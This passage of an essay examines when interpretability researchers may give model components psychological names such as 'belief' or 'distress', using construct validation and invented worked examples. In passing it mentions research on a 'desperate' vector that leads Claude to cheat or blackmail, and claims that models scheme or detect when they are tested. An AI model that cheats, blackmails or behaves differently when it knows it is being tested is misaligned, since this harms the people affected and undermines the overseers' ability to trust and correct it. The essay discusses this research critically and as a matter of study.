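These examples are effective against naming a component from a picture, but less effective against naming it from both the information it carries and how the network uses it. The Argentina-shaped pattern correlates with thoughts of Aristotle, not Argentina, so an information principle gives the right answer. Researchers can also show the animal network thousands of photographs and check whether the unit responds to snouts but not to other dark, rounded shapes. Then they can switch the unit off and see whether the network gets worse at recognising dogs. Cappelen and Dever accept that a causal connection with snouts could, with the right philosophical theory, explain why something represents them. Ordinary interpretability methods can provide evidence of that connection, but they can't provide the theory.

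If Cappelen and Dever are right, we can learn little from a failed probe about whether a model has a capacity, and we need a further argument to infer from a successful one what the model is thinking. They still think probe results can be interesting as descriptions of what causes a model's behaviour and may help researchers control it.

### Can a part believe anything?

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker raised a different objection in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They complained that neuroscientists described brains and brain regions as believing, deciding or interpreting things. They argued that a person believes things and the person's brain doesn't, just as a clock keeps time and its spring doesn't. They used the term "mereological fallacy" for the mistake of attributing to a part what makes sense only of the whole.

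Bennett and Hacker's argument relies on Wittgenstein's view that we learn psychological words by applying them to people and to creatures that behave like people. Someone who believes it is raining can take an umbrella, warn a friend or turn out to be mistaken. An attention head can't do any of these things, so they would call the claim that a head believes something senseless rather than false, because nothing would count as its being true.

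Most researchers don't mean that an attention head believes anything. When Zhu and colleagues wrote that heads encode the belief status of other agents, they meant that the heads carry information about beliefs such as Noor's. Bennett and Hacker had doubts about this language too, since a map in the ordinary sense needs someone to read it. But "encode" can simply mean that the activations vary with Noor's belief and that later layers respond to the difference, which doesn't require a reader inside the network.

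Dennett gave a more general reply. A capacity of the whole can consist of simpler functions that its parts carry out, and those parts can have still simpler parts, until the components are so simple that they require no intelligence. The lookback mechanism that Prakash and colleagues found illustrates this. None of its steps requires an idea of Carla's mind, but together they produce an answer to a question about what she believes.

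This reply allows researchers to explain a psychological capacity through parts of a network, but it doesn't justify naming each part after the whole capacity. "Retrieves what is stored with these identifiers" is a better name for one of those parts than "theory of mind".

If Bennett and Hacker are right, a causal result can still show what a model needs to answer questions about beliefs, just as damage to a muscle can show what a person needs to walk. The psychological term would apply, if at all, to the whole. With language models, it isn't obvious what the whole is. Goldstein and Levinstein tend to treat questions about representation as being about the language model, and questions about action as being about the chatbot a company builds on it. Anthropic's researchers also distinguish the model from the Assistant, the character whose lines it writes.

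### Does the mechanism have to be human?

Some people object that language models work too differently from brains to share any psychological capacity with them. The usual reply is that mental states are multiply realisable, meaning that different physical systems can have the same kind of state. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that an octopus could feel pain although its nervous system is very unlike ours. If so, pain can't be just a particular kind of activity in a human brain. A state would count as pain because of its role, for example because it results from injury and leads the animal to protect itself.

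*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes how researchers have extended the study of cognition from primates and birds to bees, octopuses and even slime moulds, which have no neurons. One interpretation of this practice is that cognition can arise in many systems with different structures, provided their parts are suitably arranged. The paper leaves the difficult question of which arrangements are suitable to cognitive science.

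Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's way of solving a problem just because people solve it differently. People probably don't keep track of Bob and Carla by giving them ordering identifiers, but this alone is no reason to deny that a model tracks their beliefs. We also don't know in detail how people track beliefs, so it is hard to judge how similar a model's mechanism is to the human one.

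Chalmers thinks the ordinary meaning of "belief" is broad enough to include a Martian who seemed to have beliefs. Even if it weren't, researchers could define a broader notion that doesn't require a mind. In that sense, a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of raising it to 70. The broader definition makes the terms easier to apply but less informative, and readers who see "belief" may well assume the stronger meaning.

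Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that a conscious, intelligent mind needs only an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's, whatever structure supports it. If he is right, searching for particular components tells us little about whether there is a mind. Block's machine, which produces the right replies from a list of stored conversations, was meant to persuade us that internal structure does matter. But we can deny that the machine understands without requiring a human mechanism, since many other mechanisms are possible between such a list and a human brain.

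Multiple realisability also supports applying some psychological terms to networks more than others. Cognitive empathy is a promising candidate, because working out what someone feels is a task, and different systems might do it in different ways. Affective empathy requires having a corresponding feeling. If feelings depend only on functional roles, a network could in principle have them, but if they depend on something biological, functional similarity would not be enough.

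How closely a network's mechanism resembles the brain's is therefore weak evidence about whether the network has theory of mind. Ordering identifiers may be a good way to track beliefs in a story about Bob and Carla. If the model lost track of the characters' beliefs when a third character arrived under a false name, in a story that people follow easily, that would count against this method.

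## What evidence should a psychological label require?

Researchers have to name the components they find without waiting for philosophers to agree on what a belief is. Psychologists had a similar problem in the 1950s, when they had tests for traits such as anxiety but no definition that settled what the tests measured. They developed an approach called construct validation, which researchers can apply to attention heads with few changes.

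### A network of predictions

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an imaginary test called X. Students' scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone who only wants to predict sweating can use the test without interpreting it. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, others can reply that it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at this news.

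The two interpretations predict different correlations with other measures. If X measures anxiety, its scores should correlate with an established anxiety questionnaire (0.68 in the example) and with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers (0.45). If X measures ambition, its scores should correlate with the students' career aims and values, but in the example they hardly do. Cronbach and Meehl called such a set of expected relations a nomological network. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and a test can be named after the construct if its scores show the relations the theory predicts and lack those it doesn't predict.

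A correlation can also be too high to support a label. Older children should do better on an intelligence test, but Cronbach and Meehl would distrust a question that correlated at 0.95 with age in a primary school. Some empathy directions perfectly separate examples of empathy from examples of its absence. These results deserve similar suspicion, because real examples of the two should overlap somewhat.

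If a psychological label fits the heads that carry information about Noor's belief, they should respond to her beliefs about meeting times as well as milk, and their activity should change if a coworker tells her about the swap. Their activity should also help predict which customers she offers the pitcher to. The heads should respond much less to an outdated bus schedule.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) recommends this approach over two later ones for tests of language models. According to the psychologist Denny Borsboom, a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks this demands too much, because it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to possess theory of mind, and interpretability researchers have mostly isolated representations or mechanisms for narrower things,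 such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead asked whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben thinks this gives researchers little help in working out what a complex construct is.

His case against the causal approach is weaker for components than for benchmarks. Someone who gives an attention head a psychological label is already claiming that the head helps cause the model's answers, and can test this by intervening on it. The network of predictions is still needed to show that the label is correct.

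Researchers also have to decide which relations to expect. Freiesleben suggests starting with those found in people, because readers will understand the terms that way, but accepts that models may differ. For example, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that in simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter tells participants to give a learner electric shocks, models prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models given no personality. When an expected relation fails, the measure may be poor or the human theory may not fit the model, and in either case the evidence for using the human term is weaker.

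### Several traits by several methods

Two measures can agree because they share a flaw. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Schimmack (2021) explains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that measures of the same trait should correlate across methods (convergent validity), and that they should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits do (discriminant validity).

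As an invented example, suppose a researcher is looking for heads that track beliefs in a model with 1,024 heads. She gives each head four scores. Two come from stories about where a character thinks an object is, and two come from stories without characters, which only require the model to track where an object is. For each kind of story, one score is the accuracy of a probe on the head, and the other is how far the model's accuracy falls when she removes the head. Across all the heads, the scores correlate as follows:

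| | Belief, probe | Location, probe | Belief, removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, probe | 0.78 | | |
| Belief, removal | 0.62 | 0.58 | |
| Location, removal | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The two belief scores agree reasonably well (0.62), so a researcher who measured only belief might be satisfied. But the belief probe agrees almost as well with the removal score for location (0.57). If the errors of the two methods are unrelated, she can estimate how closely the two traits would correlate without measurement error:

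*r* = √(0.57 × 0.58) / √(0.62 × 0.64) ≈ 0.91

The highest correlations in the table, 0.78 and 0.81, are between different traits measured by the same method. The "belief" scores therefore hardly distinguish tracking beliefs from tracking locations, and they fail the test of discriminant validity. Perhaps some heads are easy to probe for almost anything, and some are important for almost any question.

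Real measures can fail in the same way. Schimmack reports a study in which mothers, fathers and teachers rated how well children listened and how organised they were, two items from a checklist for attention disorders. When two people rated the same quality, their ratings correlated at 0.42 on average. When one rated listening and the other organisation, the average was 0.40. In a statistical model, the estimated correlation between the two underlying qualities was 0.99. The neuron circuits that Li and Subramani compared did even worse, because they depended more on the method than on the task.

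The researcher should predict in advance how much the two traits will overlap, rather than aim for a correlation of zero, because a model can't track where Noor thinks the milk is without keeping track of the milk. A few heads that deal only with beliefs would barely affect correlations across 1,024 heads, so the table tests a way of measuring heads, and a claim about one head needs evidence about that head.

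### Standards proposed for interpretability

Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field still has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. Several groups have proposed standards. One can test whether a standard addresses a component's name or only its mechanism by changing the name and checking whether any result would change.

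In an early proposal, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) sets three requirements for an ideal circuit. The circuit should do the task as well as the whole model, the rest of the model should be unable to do the task without it, and it should contain no unnecessary connections. The researchers turned each requirement into a statistical test and applied the tests to six published circuits. Two circuits that had been built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of the four found in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed one, and two, including the circuit for indirect object identification, passed none. A circuit passes if the test finds no significant departure from the ideal, so a poor circuit could pass if the researchers used too few examples.

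Shi and colleagues also used easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones, and concluded that the published circuits were far from random. But even these comparisons are only as reliable as the score they use. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit can score better on standard measures than another of the same size that reproduces the model's behaviour more closely. Calculating these scores involves replacing the signals from outside the circuit, which changes the conditions in which the remaining components work.

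Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat an interpretation as a program that people can read, with steps that match successive stages of the network. One function translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, as a probe does, and another translates symbols back into activations. The program then has to meet four conditions, or axioms, with an error rate no higher than a stated limit:

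1. When the program runs from the beginning, its symbols after each step match those read from the network.
2. When a single step starts from the network's own state, its result matches the network's.
3. The network gives the same answer if the program's steps replace all its stages up to any point.
4. The network gives the same answer if one step of the program replaces the matching stage.

The first and third conditions are necessary because errors can accumulate. If a program has ten steps and each is right 95% of the time, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Earlier studies often tested steps only one at a time.

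A researcher could rename a variable in the program from "belief" to McDermott's G0034 without changing any of the four error rates. Palumbo and colleagues leave this issue aside because they consider it subjective whether people can understand a program. The tests by Shi and colleagues and the checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) don't depend on names either. The checklist includes tests on new data, random baselines and repeated searches with different random seeds.

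*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its role. For example, suddenly silencing a brain region that zebra finches use when they sing disrupts their song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. The sudden change apparently also disturbs other regions, so the disruption doesn't reveal what the silenced region normally does. Hu and colleagues want researchers to state the operation they think a component performs and test predictions that follow from it. Researchers should also treat the choice of a head, a direction or a circuit as a hypothesis, they argue, and check which findings hold across different models and conditions. But these principles concern computational roles and don't explain when a role deserves a psychological name.

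The proposal that deals most directly with names is Mechanistic Validity, an online framework last updated in May 2026. Its main pages name no authors, so its recommendations have to stand on their arguments. It distinguishes showing that a head belongs to a circuit from showing that the head is a "name mover", and describes the unannounced step from one to the other as the field's most common overclaim. The framework recommends a rule that states which measurements would make a head a name mover, and requires researchers to say beforehand which result would count against their claim. It also recommends testing a circuit on a related task and reporting the result as a ratio:

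selectivity = (score on its own task − score on the related task) / score on its own task

A "belief" circuit that scored 0.9 on false beliefs and 0.8 on outdated schedules would have a selectivity of only 0.11.

The framework's best example of a well-supported name is "induction head". This kind of head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and attends to the word that followed it. From the name, one can also predict that a head in an earlier layer will work together with it, that the model will handle repeated sequences well, and that this ability will appear at a particular stage of training. By contrast, Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the name of the much-studied circuit for "indirect object identification" as only "partially" supported. Since that rating comes after years of work on a narrow task, "theory of mind" needs far more evidence than most studies have offered.

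Under all these proposals, one high score isn't enough, and researchers should test an interpretation in ways it could fail. The proposals differ on what an ideal interpretation looks like. For example, Shi and colleagues penalise unnecessary connections, while Palumbo and colleagues don't require a small circuit. None of the proposals could show that "belief" is the wrong name unless someone chose the right comparison, such as the outdated schedule.

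### Claims, evidence and wording

The table below applies these ideas to the five claims a label can imply, using the example of a head that supposedly tracks beliefs.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would refute it | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable | A probe succeeds on new stories without known shortcuts, and researchers report its score beside that of an untrained network | Accuracy falls to chance when a telltale word is equally common in both kinds of story | "A probe can predict from this head whether a statement fits the character's belief" |
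| The model uses it | Changing what the head carries changes the answers as predicted, and random changes of the same size don't | A test sensitive enough to detect an effect finds none, even with possible backup heads removed | "The model uses what this head carries to answer these questions" |
| It serves this capacity in particular | The effect is much larger than on equally difficult control questions, and several methods agree | The effect on outdated schedules is about as large | "This head matters more for belief questions than for questions about outdated records" |
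| It plays a known part in an algorithm | The proposed steps predict the results of swaps, including in stories where rival descriptions disagree | A rival description predicts the results better | "In these stories, this head retrieves what the model has stored with the character" |
| The algorithm amounts to the human capacity | The whole model shows the successes, failures and relations to other abilities that a stated theory of the capacity predicts, and the algorithm explains them | The pattern breaks in cases central to the capacity, such as predicting what someone will do | "The model has this part of theory of mind, as this theory defines it" |

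The table is a synthesis that doesn't appear in any of the published standards. The first two rows combine controls from research on probes and interventions. The third follows Campbell and Fiske and the selectivity test in Mechanistic Validity, and the fourth draws on causal abstraction and on Hu and colleagues. The fifth extends Cronbach and Meehl's approach from psychological tests to networks. The exact wordings are also new, but the principle behind them comes from Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, which suggests, for example, writing that components are "causally involved" in a behaviour when patching is the only evidence.

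Philosophical disagreements mostly affect the last row. Someone who agrees with Dennett, for example, could accept its wording without knowing the algorithm.

### A head for the listener's distress

Suppose a team reports that an attention head in layer 14 of a model "represents the listener's distress". In one of the team's dialogues, Dev tells Lena that her dog has run away. The results below are invented.

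The team first trains a probe on the head. The probe detects whether the listener is distressed with 88% accuracy on new dialogues, where words such as "lost" and "sorry" are equally common whether or not the listener is distressed. A probe in the same place in an untrained network reaches 61%. This supports the claim that the listener's distress can be decoded from the head.

Next, they replace the head's output with its average. The model's accuracy on questions like "How does Lena feel?" falls from 84% to 70%, while doing the same to random heads in the layer lowers it to 83% on average. The model therefore uses something in the head's output to answer these questions.

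They then try other questions that the intact model finds about equally hard. Replacing the head's output lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points on questions about the speaker's distress, 2 on questions about the listener's joy, and 1 on questions about where things are. The last two drops are small, so the intervention hasn't simply damaged the model in general. But the head matters about as much for the speaker's distress as for the listener's, so the team has to drop the word "listener's" from the label.

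The label "distress" fails at the next step. In nearly all the dialogues, the distressed person has just received bad news, so the head might carry information about either the distress or the news. The researchers write new dialogues in which only one of the two is present. In one, Lena gave the dog away long ago and only shrugs when she hears it has run away. When the researchers copy the head's activations from this dialogue into a neutral one, the model usually says that the listener is upset. In another, Lena cries although nobody has told her anything, and replacing the head's output hardly affects the answer. The head apparently carries the information that someone has received bad news.

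The evidence therefore justifies saying that the head "passes on that a character has received bad news, which the model uses to answer questions about distress". This description is more useful than the original because it predicts that the model may wrongly describe Lena as upset about a dog she no longer cares about. To claim that the model can recognise distress as people do, the team would have to test the whole model on cases where people hide their distress or express it indirectly. None of these results would show that the model shares anyone's distress. The original phrase could also have misled readers about whose distress it meant, because the listener in a chat may be the model itself.

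### Does psychology meet this standard?

One objection is that these requirements are stricter than those psychologists follow. Schimmack agrees that psychologists often claim validity without good evidence. He cites studies suggesting that only about 30% to 50% of the variation in rating-scale scores reflects what the scales are supposed to measure. If researchers can study human empathy with such measures, it may seem unfair to demand more from those who study networks.

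But a poor empathy questionnaire can still measure, however badly, something that people have. With a network, researchers often don't know whether the name refers to anything, so a weak measure leaves them unsure whether the capacity exists at all. Better evidence is also easier to collect for networks. Freiesleben points out that psychologists struggle to give the same people tests of many abilities, while researchers can easily give one model many more tasks.

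The objection does show that validity should be treated as a matter of degree. Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state how valid a test is, as definitely as possible. A team could report that its "belief" score correlates at 0.91 with location tracking after correction for error, and let readers judge how much the word "belief" adds to "location tracking."

### Washoe, Nim and generous names

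Another objection is that strict naming could cause researchers to miss useful findings. If Anthropic's researchers had called their "desperate" vector "vector 43", they might not have thought to test whether it leads Claude to cheat or blackmail. Rough names have helped other sciences too. Cronbach and Meehl describe how the idea of temperature began with things feeling hot or cold. Thermometers became credible partly because they agreed with this feeling, but then proved more reliable than the feeling itself.

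The history of temperature is a good argument for using psychological names as hypotheses. People improved the idea of temperature by trusting thermometers over their own sense of heat when the two disagreed. Psychological names can guide research in the same way, as long as researchers run experiments that could show a name is wrong, and don't put it in a title until they have.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes weak standards of evidence in research on ape language. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. Francine Patterson's gorilla, Koko, learned over 1,000. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which became famous as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. But researchers had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by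 chance, or decided what would count as language. They had often raised the animals themselves and badly wanted them to succeed.

The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast and hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for wild apes. He recorded Nim's interactions with the trainers, analysed them statistically, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's best-known long "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange, with no grammar. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from ape-language research altogether. Washoe had still learned her 132 signs, but the generous interpretation had tied such findings to a claim about language that failed.

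Researchers can prompt a language model in a similar way. Chulo and Joshi may have done this by ending each text with words that would normally be followed by the name of a cognitive action.

One of Summerfield and colleagues' examples applies to probes, although they wrote mainly about claims that AI systems scheme against people, which rest on behaviour instead of internal components. Some researchers found that models could distinguish transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations, and concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to saying that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can recognise indoor scenes. Researchers could make the same mistake about a model that detects distress in a dialogue.

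The comparison with apes has limits. Terrace spent long hours going through videos, but researchers with access to a model's weights can often add a missing control in an afternoon, so they have less excuse for leaving it out.

### Are neutral names safer?

Names that sound purely technical can mislead too. When Xu removed "name mover" heads from Pythia, the model's accuracy on the task they were named for went up. "Router", "value slot" and "copying head" also imply something about what a component does. Even "merely copying" has to be tested, for instance with the brochure that lists the wrong city for the World Cup final. McDermott's G0034 avoids the problem, but only because readers can't predict anything from it.

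Neutral names should therefore meet the same standard as psychological ones, though a wrong psychological name can have more serious consequences. Someone who wrongly believes that a head is a router will probably misunderstand the model's wiring, but someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot represents their distress may trust it in a crisis or worry about its feelings. A psychological name also brings more expectations from everyday life, so it can be wrong in more ways.

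### Judging a label by its usefulness

A pragmatist would say that a label is justified if it helps people predict and control a model, whether or not the model has the state the label names. Freiesleben defends talk of models' capabilities partly on these grounds. Interpretability researchers are having a related argument about their methods. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts Neel Nanda, who wants to judge progress by practical results on real models even if researchers only partly understand those models, with Leo Gao, who hopes that a deeper understanding of circuits will still apply when models change. Joshi and colleagues describe the pragmatic approach as improving methods against measurable proxies instead of trying to explain behaviour from a model's internals.

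This view is attractive for names because researchers don't have to settle what desperation is. The "desperate" vector is useful if watching it helps them catch cheating and subtracting it prevents blackmail. But subtracting it works equally well under any other name, so this control shows only that the vector is useful. Researchers have to justify the name separately, using the predictions people make because of it.

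Researchers could test this directly by telling one group of people that a vector represents desperation and another group that it represents urgency. Both groups would then predict how active the vector will be in 200 new texts, and what will happen when researchers steer with it. If both groups are right 80% of the time, the evidence gives no reason to prefer "desperation". If the first group gets 85% right and the second 65%, "desperation" helps people predict the vector's activity and effects better than "urgency" does. To keep the test fair, the researchers could register the predictions in advance and check them on models they hadn't used before, as Bugaud proposes in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* for claims about mechanisms.

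The people making the predictions should include ordinary users, since they will also read the label. An engineer may know that "represents distress" refers to a few hundred labelled dialogues, but Freiesleben warns that people naturally understand such terms as they would when talking about another person. If users who hear that a model represents distress expect it to notice when they are upset, and it usually doesn't, the label is bad even by the pragmatist's standard.
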